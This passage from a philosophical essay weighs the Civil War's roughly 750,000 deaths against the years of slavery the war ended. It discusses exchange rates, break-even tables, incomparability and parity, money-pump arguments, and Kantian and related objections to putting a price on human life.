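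The next table puts these sources on one scale. The first two weights come from dividing the narrower costs in Hornbeck and Logan by the $420 that stands for a year of life. This division is crude, and Hornbeck and Logan did not do it. The last column shows how many more years slavery would have had to last without the war for a war with 750,000 deaths to break even.

| Source of the weight | Weight of a year of slavery | Years needed to break even |
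|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labour | 0.24 | 31.5 |
| Gang labour plus control of the remaining hours | 0.43 | 17.5 |
| Depression, anxiety and fear, added together | 0.56 | 13.4 |
| Enslavement assumed to cost as much as death | 1.00 | 7.5 |

The first three rows leave out most of what made slavery terrible, such as whippings and the sale of children. Yet even at the lowest weight, the war prevented as much harm as it caused if slavery would otherwise have lasted into the 1890s. To deny that the war's total was favourable, someone would have to believe that slavery was close to ending anyway or that a year of it was much less bad than these partial measures imply, and neither belief is easy to defend.

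### People who said they preferred death

The people who lived through slavery are the best judges of how bad it was. "Liberty or death" was a common saying among enslaved people. In the 1930s the Works Progress Administration, a federal agency, interviewed former slaves. The historian David Doddington, whom Hornbeck and Logan cite, found many who said they would rather die than go back. Walter Rim, one of those interviewed, described a man named Bob Love who was so frightened of a whipping that he cut his throat and dived into a river. Peter Bruner, caught while escaping, told his captor he would rather be killed than taken home.

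Taken literally, a preference for death puts the weight above 1, but there are reasons not to take it literally. Bob Love was facing one whipping, and what he would do to avoid it doesn't establish how bad the rest of his life was. Fugitives who told their stories had already shown an unusual willingness to risk their lives. People also say they would rather die when they mean something is unbearable. Patrick Henry demanded liberty or death in response to British rule, which was mild compared with slavery.

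It would be a worse mistake to infer from the rarity of suicide that most enslaved people found their lives worth living. Many had children or parents who needed them, and enslavers punished the families of those who resisted. A person who stays alive in hope of freedom is choosing slavery now with some chance of escape later, so her choice is even weaker evidence that she would find her life worth living if she knew she would never escape.

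The risk of death that people would accept to escape slavery is a finer measure of how bad it was for them than their declarations. Suppose an enslaved woman can attempt an escape that will either free her or kill her, and she is undecided when the chance of death is one in three. Then a life in slavery is a third as bad for her as death. This is the standard gamble that health economists use, with slavery in place of an illness. Most real escape attempts failed without killing anybody, and the fugitive was returned and flogged, so we can't work out how bad slavery was compared with death from the number of people who tried to escape.

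Military service is the nearest thing to a large-scale case. About 180,000 Black soldiers, most of them formerly enslaved, fought for the Union, and by the figure that Barceló and colleagues use, 36,000 of them died, or one in five. Many of these soldiers knew slavery firsthand and judged that ending it was worth a serious risk to their own lives. But the death rate is not a precise measure of the risk they would accept for their own freedom, because few could have known the odds, recruiters forced some to enlist, and many had already reached Union lines and were fighting to free other people.

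### Who died, and who had agreed to

For those soldiers, the people who bore the risk were nearly the same people who gained. But most of the dead, on both sides, were white men in no danger of enslavement. The total is the same whichever group the deaths fall on, and it would be the same if all 750,000 had been volunteers or if a general had chosen them by lot from people who wanted no part in the war.

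Many soldiers volunteered, but often to preserve the Union rather than to end slavery, and accepting a risk for one purpose doesn't mean accepting it for every good that results. Others had no choice. Goldin and Lewis (1975), in *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War*, report that the Union drafted about 162,500 men who either served or sent a substitute, and that the Confederacy conscripted about 300,000. A substitute cost around $150, so a drafted man with money could pay a poorer one to take the risk for him.

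Goldin and Lewis also examined whether Union soldiers' pay compensated them for the danger. They estimate that soldiers received $256 million more in total than they would have at civilian wages, or about $700 per Union death. The average soldier who died lost about $2,650 in future earnings. They conclude that soldiers either underestimated the danger or served out of duty. Either way, their wages don't show how much they valued their lives, and the consent that economists rely on when they use builders' wages to value lives is mostly missing.

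The deaths may not all count equally. Many philosophers hold that people who take part in a serious wrong can become liable to defensive force, meaning they lose the right not to be harmed by those stopping them. McMahan applies this to soldiers who fight for an unjust cause. Barceló and colleagues put the deaths at more than 400,000 on the Union side and close to 300,000 on the Confederate side. If only Union deaths count, the break-even weight falls from 7 ÷ T to about 4 ÷ T, or 0.2 for T = 20. If Confederate deaths count half as much as Union deaths, it is 5.5 ÷ T.

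Counting Confederate deaths as zero goes too far. Most Confederate soldiers came from families that owned no slaves, and a nineteen-year-old conscript had little choice about fighting. Even a fully liable person's death is a loss to him and to those who love him, and freeing the slaves without it would have been better. Liability affects whether killing him wronged him, which is a different question from how bad the outcome was. Liability also gives no reason to discount the deaths Downs wrote about, since a family who escaped from a plantation and died of smallpox in a Union camp were clearly not liable.

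The Union's leaders can weigh the war's deaths against the years of slavery it prevented. The Confederacy's leaders accepted the same deaths in order to prolong slavery, so any weight given to the harm of slavery adds to the case against their choice instead of offsetting the deaths.

### Killing to prevent enslavement

Just war theory treats the weighing of deaths against freedom as a question of proportionality. The historians Charles and Mary Beard thought the war cleared the way for American industry. Goldin and Lewis tested a version of this claim and found no sign that the North, or the country as a whole, came out richer. Hurka would not have counted such a gain in the war's favour anyway. Ending slavery clearly does count, but it is harder to say how many deaths it can justify when most of the enslaved would have stayed alive without the war.

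The philosopher David Rodin posed a similar problem about national defence in *War and Self-Defense* (2002). He considered an invader who wants to take over a country's government and will shed no blood unless the inhabitants resist. If a nation's right to fight is just its citizens' right to defend their own lives, it is hard to see how they may start killing, since nobody's life is in danger until they do. Yet most people believe a country may resist.

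Rodin's problem is serious for anyone who defends the Civil War only as a fight to hold the Union together. If the North had let the seceding states go, few Northerners would have died. The problem might seem equally serious for a war against slavery, since an enslaved person who obeys will usually live. Like the bloodless invader, the enslaver threatens to hurt people only if they resist.

One reply comes from criminal law. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template from the American Law Institute that many states have drawn on, lets people use deadly force when they believe it necessary to protect themselves against death, serious injury, kidnapping or rape. It isn't wrong for a kidnapping victim to shoot her captor, even if he sincerely promises to feed her well and release her in a month. Slavery is kidnapping that lasts for life and passes to the victim's children. So lethal resistance can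 be proportionate even without a threat to life, and an invader who means to enslave the inhabitants is different from one who only wants to govern them.

But we can't get an exchange rate from such laws. They permit killing the kidnapper and would permit killing three kidnappers to free one captive, yet nobody infers that a month's captivity is three times as bad as death. The kidnappers could have avoided their deaths by letting her go. The same laws don't permit her to kill even one innocent passer-by to get free. They support the enslaved person who kills an overseer, and probably the stranger who comes to help, but they give much less support to a commander whose campaign will also spread smallpox among refugees.

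### The alternatives to war

A favourable total shows only that the war was better than T more years of slavery. Hurka distinguishes proportionality, which compares a war with not fighting, from necessity, which compares it with less harmful ways of achieving the same good. A war can be proportionate by a wide margin and still be unnecessary.

The obvious alternative was to buy the slaves' freedom, as Britain had done in its colonies in the 1830s. At $750 each, freeing 4 million people would have cost $3 billion. Goldin and Lewis put the direct cost of the war to both sides at about $6.7 billion, including destroyed property and the lost earnings of the dead and wounded. Their broader estimate, based on how much less Americans consumed than they would have without the war, is $14.7 billion, though it also includes some effects of emancipation. The $3 billion would also have been a transfer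 from taxpayers to slaveholders that destroyed nothing, whereas most of what the war cost was used up or destroyed.

On paper, then, purchase was far better, but that does not show the war was unnecessary. Slaveholders had to agree to sell, or a government had to be able to make them. In late 1861 Lincoln drafted a plan to pay for emancipation in Delaware, which had fewer than 2,000 enslaved people, but its supporters could not get enough votes. In 1862 most congressmen from the slave states that had stayed in the Union turned down a similar offer. The states that left had done so to keep slavery, so they were even less likely to accept. Parliament could impose a purchase on distant colonies, but Congress had no such power over Virginia.

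These alternatives affect the formula through T. If the government could have arranged a purchase within two years, the war spared people only two years of slavery and the break-even weight is 3.75, which almost nobody would accept. If every peaceful route would have taken until the 1890s, the break-even weight is about 0.25. Two people who agree exactly on how bad slavery was can therefore disagree about the war if they disagree about what Southern politicians would have accepted.

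The people who made the decision also did not have these numbers. When Lincoln called for 75,000 volunteers to serve for three months in April 1861, neither he nor his opponents foresaw hundreds of thousands of deaths, and he was not yet proposing to free anyone in the seceding states. Whether the war was worth the deaths is therefore a separate question from whether anyone was justified in starting or continuing it, given what they could know. By January 1863, when the Emancipation Proclamation made freedom an aim of the war, the earlier deaths could not be undone. The choice was then between the further deaths needed to win and the slavery that would survive a negotiated peace. The break-even weight for that choice was lower than for the war as a whole.

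## The argument that lives and freedom cannot be precisely ranked

Someone could know how many people died in the Civil War and how long slavery would have lasted without it, yet still be unable to say how many years of slavery are as bad as a death. Many philosophers think more study would not help, because there is no exact answer. Their main argument works by slightly improving one of two options.

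Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. The rescue policy would save 100 lives. The freedom policy would end 2,000 years of slavery, by freeing 100 people who would each have spent another 20 years in it. An official who knows all this thinks hard and can't call either policy better. The argument then runs:

1. The rescue policy is neither better nor worse than the freedom policy.
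2. A rescue policy that saves 101 lives is better than one that saves 100.
3. The improved rescue policy is still not better than the freedom policy.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
5. So the original policies are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incomparable.

If the two policies had been exactly equally good, the smallest extra benefit would have made one better than the other. The official has changed one policy so that it saves one more life, and it is still not better than the other, so the two were not exactly equally good.

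Chang named this the small improvement argument, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, versions about preferences go back to the 1950s. Raz's example compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) deny that the argument must be a problem for anyone who wants to choose rationally. They suggest that the problem arises, if at all, for people whose rankings are complete. An official who insists on ranking every pair might call the freedom policy exactly as good as saving 100 lives and also exactly as good as saving 101. That ranking is intransitive, because saving 101 lives is better than saving 100. An official who leaves both pairs unranked avoids this contradiction, though the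 ranking is incomplete.

### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability or parity

The simplest explanation of the official's hesitation is that one policy is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the official doesn't know which. People often hesitate because they lack knowledge, and this may feel just like facing options that have no ranking. Some philosophers also argue that the logic of words like "taller" requires that, of any two people, one is at least as tall as the other, and that "better" works the same way. But it is unclear what the official doesn't know. An official could read a full biography of everyone concerned and still be unable to decide. The missing truth would have to be something like "a death is as bad as 23 years and four months of slavery", and it is hard to see what would make it true.

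Broome prefers to explain the hesitation by vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Carlson (2003) sets out how Broome applies this to value. We can compare the freedom policy, as a fixed standard, with rescue policies that save 1,000 lives, 999 and so on down to one. Policies that save the most lives are better than the standard, and those that save the fewest are worse. Some policies in between may be neither definitely better nor definitely worse. Raz could say that "better" and "worse" are both false of many of these policies, whereas Broome says that they are neither true nor false.

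Broome also argues that the zone can't be one of incomparability. His argument depends on the collapsing principle, by which x is better than y if it is false that y is better than x and not false that x is better than y. Suppose the zone ends at around 400 lives. Nobody believes that a single life marks the edge, so a policy that saves 390 might be a borderline case. It is clearly not worse than the freedom policy, and the claim that it is better is neither true nor false. But the collapsing principle then implies that it is better, so it can't be a borderline case. A zone of incomparability would therefore need a sharp edge. Since the edge is obviously blurred, Broome concludes that the whole zone is one of vagueness.

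Few of Broome's critics accept the principle. In one proposed counterexample, two alarm clocks differ only in that one is waterproof. Alarm clocks seldom get wet, so it may be indeterminate whether being waterproof makes one better. The ordinary clock is clearly not better, yet it seems wrong to conclude that the waterproof one must be. Broome has replied that it can't be indeterminate whether a feature adds to a thing's value. Carlson (2013) returns to the dispute in *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle*. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, built a model that allows for both incommensurability and vagueness. In models of this kind, one option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and the two are on a par if either preference is rationally permissible. It can then be vague which preferences are rationally permissible.

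Elson makes a better case for vagueness in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, without using the collapsing principle. Everybody already accepts that words like "better" are vague, and vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases, so there is little need to posit a further kind of gap. The small improvement argument can't refute this because, as Nicolas Espinoza points out in *The small improvement argument* (2008), it doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Step 3 requires it to be false that saving 101 lives is better, but a careful official may only be unwilling to say that it is true.

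Raz's own explanation is that people hesitate because the options have no ranking. Saving a life and freeing a slave are good for different reasons, and reasons of different kinds need not always produce a ranking. People choosing between the clarinet and the law make no mistake whichever they choose. The weakness of this view is that lives and freedom are easy to rank at the extremes. Saving a million lives, for example, is better than ending one day of slavery. If the two goods can be compared there, Raz needs to explain why they can't be compared in less extreme cases.

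Chang's idea of parity is meant to remove that puzzle. Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly, for options that stand in no positive relation at all, and thinks the official's policies do stand in one. They are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, observes that the other three explanations all assume there are only three relations. The argument for a fourth uses a chain. Start with a policy that saves 1,000 lives, which is plainly better than the freedom policy, and remove one life at a time. So small a change, and of only one kind, surely can't make comparable options incomparable. So the policy that saves 100 lives is still comparable with the freedom policy, though it is neither better, worse nor equal. (Chang's own chain runs from Michelangelo through ever less creative sculptors to one who is clearly less creative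 than Mozart.)

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough grains does, so small steps can add up to a change that no single step seems to make. Chang had anticipated this comparison and answered it, but Elson finds another way the same problem can arise in the chain. Parity remains possible, but the chain gives little reason to believe in it.

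### A range in place of a rate

Parfit also described such cases in a way that is easier to turn into arithmetic. Two poets and a novelist are competing for a prize. The novelist and the first poet are about equally good, and the second poet is slightly better than the first, but it doesn't follow that the second poet is better than the novelist. Parfit later called pairs like the novelist and the first poet imprecisely equal. He said the imprecision was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", not a result of vague words or missing knowledge.

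Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, argues that imprecision in ranking populations of different sizes comes from imprecise exchange rates between goods and bads. Some philosophers hold that adding a person whose welfare falls within a certain range makes a population neither better nor worse. Thornley objects that on these views, adding lives with nothing good or bad in them can turn a clear improvement into an undecided case. Thornley finds it more natural to say that there is often no precise truth about whether some bad is worth undergoing for some good. Adding a life that contains neither creates no such imprecision, because there is nothing to weigh.

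A range of rates works like McCarthy and colleagues' table of acceptable weights, so one option is better than another only if it is better at every rate in the range. Suppose a death is as bad as between 5 and 50 years of slavery, and a navy is considering three blockades against slave traders. In each blockade, 200 people would die. Those deaths are as bad as 1,000 years of slavery at the lowest rate and 10,000 years at the highest.

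| Years of slavery the blockade would end | Net years gained at 5 years per death | Net years gained at 50 years per death | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | +14,000 | +5,000 | Passes at every rate |
| 600 | −400 | −9,400 | Fails at every rate |
| 4,000 | +3,000 | −6,000 | Undecided |

The navy can decide on the first two blockades without settling on a rate. The third would pass at every rate only if the navy cut the deaths from 200 to 80.

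The range also fits the official's hesitation. At these rates, saving 100 lives is worth between 500 and 5,000 years, and saving 101 is worth between 505 and 5,050. The freedom policy's 2,000 years fall inside both ranges, and the rescue policy would have to save 400 people to be better. Anyone who thinks saving 390 people is clearly better than freeing 100 people from 20 years of slavery each would need a narrower range. There is a strong case for some imprecision, but a tenfold range needs a separate argument.

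If one death is as bad as 5 to 50 years of slavery, the Civil War's 750,000 deaths were as bad as 3.75 to 37.5 million years of slavery, or about 11 months to 9.4 years for each of the 4 million enslaved people. So if slavery would otherwise have lasted another ten years, ending it outweighed the war's deaths at every rate in the range. But the range is invented, and a cautious person might widen it. The weight derived earlier from wages for gang labour would raise the top of the range to about 168 years per death. Ending slavery would then outweigh the deaths at every rate only if slavery would otherwise have lasted into the late 1890s.

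### Packages and gambles

Two undecided policies can add up to a clear improvement. Suppose the navy could also move ships from another coast to a rescue mission, which would save 210 lives but allow 3,900 more years of slavery. This policy is also undecided, since the lives are worth between 1,050 and 10,500 years. But the rescue mission and the blockade would together save 10 lives and prevent 100 years of slavery, which is better whatever the exchange rate between lives and years. A navy that considers policies one at a time and rejects every undecided one would miss this improvement.

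Something similar happens with gambles. Suppose that a coin toss decides what each of two programmes will achieve:

| Programme | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Saves 100 lives | Ends 2,000 years of slavery |
| Second | Ends 2,010 years of slavery | Saves 101 lives |

However the coin lands, the second programme's result won't be better than the first's, because these numbers of lives saved and years of slavery ended are incomparable. Some philosophers conclude that nobody has to prefer the second programme, even though it offers the same chances of slightly better outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that if gaps in a ranking are permissible at all, reason still requires us to prefer the second programme. They compare the programmes on each good separately. On average, the second saves half a life more and ends five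 more years of slavery, so it does better on both. Calculating with a range of exchange rates between the two goods gives the same answer, because the second programme has the higher expected value at every rate.

### Choosing when the range gives no answer

The four explanations give different advice about the undecided blockade. If the problem is that we don't know the true rate, the navy should weigh the possible rates by their probability. If the rate is equally likely to be 5 or 50 years of slavery per death, the average is 27.5. The blockade's 200 deaths are then as bad as 5,500 years of slavery, which is more than the 4,000 years it would prevent, so it isn't justified. But the result changes if the navy counts in deaths. A year of slavery is equally likely to be as bad as a fifth or a fiftieth of a death, which averages 0.11, so 4,000 years are as bad as 440 deaths and the blockade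 is justified. The first calculation treats the badness of slavery as known and the badness of death as uncertain, and the second does the reverse. So even someone who believes in a single true rate can't simply average the candidates.

If the trouble is vagueness, it may be indeterminate whether the navy should go ahead, and somebody will have to draw a line, as legislators do when they set the age of adulthood at 18. If the options are incomparable, the answer depends on what justifies a choice. A strict standard requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, so neither blockading nor staying in port is justified. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that no alternative be better, so either choice is justified.

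Chang rejects the weaker standard for options that stand in no positive relation, but thinks we can rationally choose either of two options that are on a par. When the reasons we are given don't settle the choice, Chang says, we can create a new one by committing ourselves to an option. Some critics doubt that parity makes any practical difference, since the navy learns only that neither course is better, whether the two are on a par or stand in no positive relation. But commitment does make a practical difference once there is a series of choices.

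### The money pump

Suppose the government adopts the weaker standard and will accept any swap that doesn't leave it with a worse policy.

1. It is planning to save 100 lives. Somebody offers it the chance to end 2,000 years of slavery instead. That isn't worse, so it swaps.
2. Somebody then offers it the chance to save 99 lives instead of ending the 2,000 years. That isn't worse either, so it swaps again.

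The government now saves 99 people when it could have saved 100, and nobody is better off for the extra death. At 5 to 50 years per death, it could repeat the cycle until it saved only 41 people, since 41 lives at 50 years each are still worth more than 2,000 years. Philosophers call this a money pump because in the usual version the victim pays a little money on each round. They use it to argue that a rational person's preferences must be complete.

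At any single exchange rate between lives and years of slavery, one of the two swaps is a mistake. If ending 2,000 years of slavery is at least as good as saving 100 lives, it is better than saving 99, so the government should not have made the second swap. If it isn't, the government should not have made the first. So if the ranking is only vague, the government has definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which swap it was. If the policies are incomparable, neither swap looks like a mistake. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) examines this difference between the two interpretations.

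The obvious defence is for the government to remember its past choices and never accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has given up the chance to save 100 lives, it then refuses to settle for saving 99. Broome has suggested something close to this. He thinks that a person who chooses law over music has thereby also chosen law over any worse career in music, though they may change their mind later if they disown the first decision. In a post called *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley makes the related point that these arguments do not prove completeness as one would prove a theorem, because they depend on substantive assumptions, one of which Thornley thinks is probably false.

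Johan Gustafsson defends the pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He holds that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open. By the second swap, the chance to save 100 lives is gone, and caring about it is like sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. His argument has some force when lives are at stake. Two governments might face the same choice between saving 99 people and ending 2,000 years of slavery. Under the rule about past choices, one of them is not allowed to save the 99, only because it once had the chance to save 100.

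If the second swap is reasonable, the mistake must lie in the first. Gustafsson therefore considers a cautious government, which avoids any path that might lead to something worse than it can have now and can't lead to anything better. This government escapes the simple pump by refusing the first swap. He then constructs a longer series that catches it anyway:

- First offer: save 99 lives, or go on.
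- Second offer: save 98 lives, or go on.
- Third offer: end 2,000 years of slavery, or go on.
- Last choice: save 100 lives, or end 1,990 years of slavery.

The government reasons backwards from the last choice, where neither option is better, so it might take either. Refusing the third offer might therefore lead to ending only 1,990 years of slavery instead of 2,000, and can't lead to anything better than 2,000, so the government would accept. Refusing the second offer therefore means ending 2,000 years of slavery, which is neither better nor worse than saving 98 lives, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer might therefore lead to saving 98 lives instead of 99, and can't lead to anything better. So the government accepts the first offer and saves 99 lives, although it could have saved 100 by refusing all three offers.

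A natural response is that the government controls the future behaviour it is guarding against, so it can resolve to refuse every offer and save the 100. Gustafsson replies that this resolution gives it no reason to save the 100 when the last choice comes, because only the options still open matter. His defence therefore depends on this assumption, which the rule about past choices contradicts. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against people who prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

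Elga and Gustafsson's (2026) *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* proves that, under modest assumptions, people who favour options with well-known odds can be pumped too, even if they rank every option. In its example, a patient must choose between an established operation with a 50% chance of success and two new ones, exactly one of which would work. Many people would prefer the established operation to either of the new ones. The proof uses a piece of news that would reverse one of their preferences whichever way it came out. So a government that fills the gaps in its ranking by favouring well-studied programmes may still give up lives for nothing.

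The rule about past choices seems a reasonable defence for the government. Ending 2,000 years of slavery was already no worse than saving 99 lives, so the government doesn't have to choose a worse policy to let its past choices decide between them. The rule doesn't tell the government which policy to choose first, and another government could start with the other policy without making a mistake. That is a reason to doubt that following the rule in effect makes a government's preferences complete, as some would say.

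Even if Gustafsson is right, completeness requires less than it seems to. He thinks it requires only a way of ranking any two options when the need arises, much as a calculator has a method for adding numbers but no list of sums. If the government picked 20 years of slavery per death, or any other rate in its range, and used it every time, neither pump would work against it. But another government could escape equally well with a rate of 30, so the money pump gives no reason to think either number is the true one.

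## The argument that a person has dignity and not a price

Many people would think a government had gone wrong by putting a number on lives at all, even if it picked a rate of 20 years of slavery per death and applied it consistently. The best-known reason comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant imagines a community of rational beings who live under laws that they give themselves, and holds that everything in it has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas something with dignity has no equivalent.

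Skill and hard work have a market price, because they serve people's needs. Wit and a lively imagination have what Kant calls an affective price, because people enjoy them without needing them. Dignity belongs only to morality, and to human beings insofar as they are capable of it. Nobody can replace a joiner as a person, even though a customer can find the same skill in another joiner. So Kant tells us always to treat people as ends and never merely as means. The word "merely" allows for cases like ordering a table, which uses the joiner as a means but is not wrong if the joiner has freely agreed.

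### From "no equivalent" to "no comparison"

The *Groundwork* does not discuss exchange rates, but its distinction suggests an argument against them:

1. If lives have an exchange rate, some amount of another good exactly makes up for the loss of a person.
2. Whatever exactly makes up for the loss of a thing is its equivalent.
3. Persons have dignity, so they have no equivalent.
4. So lives have no exchange rate.
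5. So nobody should compare the loss of a person with the loss of anything else.

The last step doesn't follow from the one before it, because a lexical ranking has no exchange rate but still puts every pair of options in order. Kant conflates the two ideas in a single sentence. He sets dignity "infinitely far above all price", which is a ranking, and adds that we can't bring the two into "computation or comparison" without attacking dignity's holiness. Perhaps he means that no calculation could change the ranking. But that is lexical priority, and anyone who applies it to lives has to explain why people may risk lives by driving to the pharmacy.

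Step 2 is doubtful too, because "makes up for" can mean either that two outcomes are equally good overall or that one person or thing replaces another, leaving nothing to miss. Suppose a couple lose a son and later have a daughter. They might think their lives have gone as well overall as they would have if he had lived, and still be appalled by the suggestion that she replaced him. An exchange rate requires only that two outcomes be equally good overall.

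Kant's remark about computation concerns the worth of a moral way of thinking, such as keeping promises on principle. He locates a person's dignity in the capacity for morality, which is different from the person's next forty years of life. A health service can compare what two treatments would do for patients without ranking the patients. An objector may answer that harms matter only because people do, so ranking the harms means ranking the people. But a mother who treats one child's broken leg before the other's grazed knee has ranked the injuries, and she may love the children equally.

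### Walden's argument from shared reasoning

Kenneth Walden (2020), in *Incomparable Numbers*, agrees that Kant's conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, and tries to supply what is missing. In his example, a monster is about to attack an island, and Helen can save either one person in one house or two people in another. Most people think she should save the two. As Tenenbaum (2023) observes in *Can't Kant Count?*, this is easy to explain for anyone who judges acts by their total results, because if each rescue has the same expected value, two rescues have more value than one. Helen reasons similarly that the three people have equal value, so the two together have more value than the one. Critics usually object to adding the values together, but Walden objects to the seemingly harmless premise that the three people have equal value.

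Walden defends two theses. Moral Incomparability is the claim that sound moral reasoning can't rely on comparing the value of a person with the value of anything else, including another person. Unrestricted Incomparability extends this to all reasoning about value. He claims that these comparisons, even "a person is more valuable than a rock," have no place in the reasoning, not that they are false.

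His argument begins with two friends who plan an afternoon's sailing. They can ask whether Captain Bligh would be better company in general. They can't sensibly ask whether he would be a better partner for *our* sail, because with him aboard it would be a different trip. Walden calls a joint activity rigid if it depends on particular people in this way. A marriage is rigid, but the activity of the Boston Red Sox is not, since the team can change its players. The argument then goes:

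1. Anyone who compares the value of two things is committed to exchanging one for the other in some circumstances. (Someone who calls myrrh ten times as valuable as frankincense, and then burgles a shop and takes only the frankincense, didn't mean it or is irrational.)
2. To consider an exchange is to suppose that one might end up without the thing.
3. To deliberate about a rigid activity is to suppose that its members take part.
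4. So nobody can coherently compare the value of the members while deliberating about the activity.
5. Moral reasoning is a rigid activity, and its members are everyone in the moral community.

The last premise comes from a view of morality as mutual accountability. Suppose Helen wants to borrow Greg's car without asking, to take her aunt to the emergency room. To decide whether she may, she has to imagine answering to Greg himself, not to a stand-in. In the same way, the three people on the island are silent partners in her reasoning about whom to save. Walden thinks that when she compares their value, she stops reasoning with them and starts treating them as objects. To reach the unrestricted thesis, he adds Kant's idea that to call something valuable is to propose a law for all rational beings, which would make all valuing a joint activity. He sketches this idea but doesn't defend it.

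But people can take part in reasoning about their own deaths. Six sailors adrift with water for five can discuss whether to draw lots. Each is a full partner in the discussion, even as he considers a future without him. Walden discusses a similar case, in which a crew plan what to do if Long John Silver dies of scurvy. He replies that they are planning a different trip, one made by the five survivors. But then Helen can say that she too is comparing futures with different survivors, and that everyone on the island is her partner while she does it.

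Moral Incomparability also rules out some explanations that seem plainly right. Walden's *Great Beyond All Comparison* (2023) opens with an invented action film whose hero catches villains planning to kill schoolchildren so they can rob the cafeteria of $300. The hero accuses their leader of having a distorted idea of the value of humanity. The natural explanation of the distortion is that the children matter far more than $300, but a believer in Moral Incomparability can't give that explanation.

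Walden's conclusions about whether Helen should save more people or fewer are mostly negative. He rules out certain reasons for acting, but no act itself. He rejects saving the two on the ground that two people have more value than one. He also rejects several alternatives that rely on equal value: tossing a coin, holding a lottery in which the pair have two chances in three, treating the second member of the pair as a tie-breaker, and saving the two because that comes closest to fulfilling a duty to save all three. A bare rule of equal treatment doesn't help much either, because too many procedures satisfy it, including a lottery to choose who will *not* be rescued. Walden leaves open whether morality recommends anything in Helen's position, so a rescuer could accept all his conclusions and still not know whom to save.

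### Friendship and the offer of money

Raz reached a similar conclusion by considering friendship in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Friends refuse to sell a friendship and are indignant at the suggestion that they might. Raz held that these reactions are part of what friendship is, as is the belief that friendship and money are incomparable, so only people who hold that belief can have friends. In his view, people who say that money matters more to them are not mistaken, but they have made themselves incapable of friendship.

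People do move away from their friends for better-paid jobs. Raz's explanation is that they are balancing different parts of their lives, whereas someone who takes cash for not seeing a friend expresses disloyalty. Similarly, many people would refuse a lump sum to breathe in a carcinogen but will accept higher wages at a plant where they breathe it in every day. So Raz could agree that economists have measured those wages correctly and still deny that the workers have put a price on their lives.

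Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, doubts that friends must believe friendship and money are incomparable. Surely a friend may think that a friendship is worth more than a dollar. Someone who had never considered the question might also decide, after reading some philosophy, that the two are comparable, and it would be odd to conclude that this person had never had a friend. Incomparability is also symmetrical. If friendship isn't comparable with money, then money isn't comparable with friendship, so believing this doesn't honour either above the other. When people call a pianist "incomparable", they mean that the pianist is far better than the rest.

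Chang proposes that friendship and money are emphatically comparable. One good is emphatically better than another if it is better and would remain better however much of the second kind of good we added. A close friendship may be emphatically better than a million dollars, because no larger sum would be better than the friendship. But not every friendship is like this. Chang describes a slightly strained acquaintance with the local butcher, which has some value but isn't better than a million dollars. Similarly, three seconds of life aren't better than a lifetime of good food. So only some goods of a kind, such as a close friendship or a long life, have this priority. This view preserves much of what people mean when they say that life has no price, while still comparing life with other goods. It leaves open whether any number of years of slavery could outweigh a death.

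### Different ways of valuing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that goods differ in *how* we should value them as well as in how much. We love our parents, respect our colleagues and admire paintings, and none of these attitudes is just a stronger or weaker form of another. In a later essay, which Chang quotes, Anderson says that goods like these have a status and not a weight. A woman torn between her mother's life and a friendship asks what she owes to each, rather than which is worth more. Anderson thinks that a comparison of value is true only if making it has some practical point, and that comparing two goods is incoherent when they play such different parts in our thinking.

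Chang replies that comparing doesn't require a common unit or a policy of maximizing value, so Anderson's points about weighing and adding don't count against it. Comparisons that look pointless can also become useful. For example, nobody needs to rank a bad poem against subway graffiti until both are entered in a contest for young artists. Similarly, a city that funds ambulances and libraries from one budget has a reason to compare them. Walden doesn't think Anderson's reasons apply to rescues either, because Helen's comparison has an obvious point and the lives at stake have the same kind of value.

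Anderson is right that valuing people involves more than choosing the better outcome. A hospital could save as many patients as possible and still lie to them or mock the dying. But such wrongs are a reason to add other duties to the calculation, and the hospital still has to decide which patients to treat.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied these ideas to law in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994). He argued separately that human values are plural, meaning they don't all reduce to one larger value, and that human goods can't be assessed along a single metric. In one of his examples, a person who feels bad about cancelling lunch with a friend could not properly offer the friend $20 as compensation. The law similarly bans some sales, such as the sale of votes, even when buyer and seller would both be happy with the deal.

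Yet the friend might well accept a lunch that costs $20. The cash is wrong because of the attitude it expresses, and the amount matters little. An agency can apply this lesson by reporting deaths, illnesses and costs separately instead of as one total in dollars, so that nobody mistakes a death for an expense. Officials must still decide whether preventing the deaths is worth the cost.

### The tragic question

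In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Martha Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes two questions that a choice can raise: the obvious question of what to do, and the tragic question of whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Nussbaum says that cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question but can't answer the tragic one, and that it often hides the tragedy by making the obvious question seem like the only one.

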